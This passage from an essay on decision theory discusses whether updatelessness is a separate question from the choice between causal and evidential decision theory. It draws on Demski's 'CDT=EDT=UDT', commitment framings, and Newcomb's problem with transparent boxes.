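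CDT also treats the two cases differently if the agent can commit itself early enough. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a CDT agent would commit, before the predictor acts, to taking one box, but would see no point in committing not to smoke. Meacham's "cohesive" decision theory builds on preferences like these. As Isaacs and Levinstein summarise it, an agent should do whatever it would have wanted to bind itself to do at the beginning of its life, before anyone had made a prediction. The theory recommends one-boxing because that fits the earlier plan, without treating the choice as good news.

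### Is updatelessness a separate question?

The late switch seems to involve two independent choices: whether to stop revising one's policy in light of later observations, and whether to rank policies by their effects or by what they indicate. On Tuesday, both of our agents make the first choice the same way, and they reach different results because they make the second differently. Soares and Fallenstein also present UDT as combining two separate ideas, and Demski's definition in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* lets us attach "updateless" to any theory by using that theory to choose a policy at birth.

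*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, a forum post, takes the separation further by treating something like cooperation with one's past self as a consideration outside decision theory. On that view, an agent that pays after tails is being loyal to its earlier self. But we still need a decision theory to work out what the earlier self would have wanted. A successor loyal to a CDT agent from Tuesday refuses to pay, while one loyal to an EDT agent from Tuesday pays.

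Demski used to treat the two questions as separate. He hoped to show that CDT and EDT agree when we describe decision problems carefully, and he attributed their remaining failures to a lack of updatelessness. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, he gives two reasons for changing his mind.

The first concerns a bet Demski had used to defend his earlier view. If CDT and EDT give different values to an act, someone can offer a CDT agent a series of bets on which it is sure to lose money. This shows that the agent's choices at different times are inconsistent. But CDT and EDT agents both choose inconsistently over time in other problems, and he saw no good reason to object to only one kind of inconsistency. If all kinds count as objections, the argument supports UDT directly.

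The second comes from Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor. Omega simulates the agent facing two full boxes, and fills the large box for the real agent only if the simulated one leaves the small box behind. A real agent that sees a full large box is therefore certain to take it alone, so taking both has probability zero and EDT can't assign it a value. The natural solution is to let the agent wonder whether it is the simulation, but that doubt alone can lead an agent to pay in counterfactual mugging, as an updateless agent would. What the agent should believe about being a simulation also depends on whether it uses CDT or EDT, so we can't settle how it treats its observations before settling how it evaluates its acts.

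Demski's second reason applies when Omega may be simulating the agent. If Omega predicts from a scan or statistics instead, the agent has no doubt about whether it is in a simulation, and we can change how it ranks policies without changing how it treats observations.

Even then, neither choice has a fixed effect, since the ranking determines the outcome if the agent switches on Tuesday but makes no difference if it switches on Sunday. We can define updatelessness without choosing between CDT and EDT, but how early an agent needs to become updateless depends on which it uses. For EDT, this timing can also depend on whether the agent conditions on building a successor or on what the successor later does. Finnveden's example of Alice and Bob relies on this distinction.
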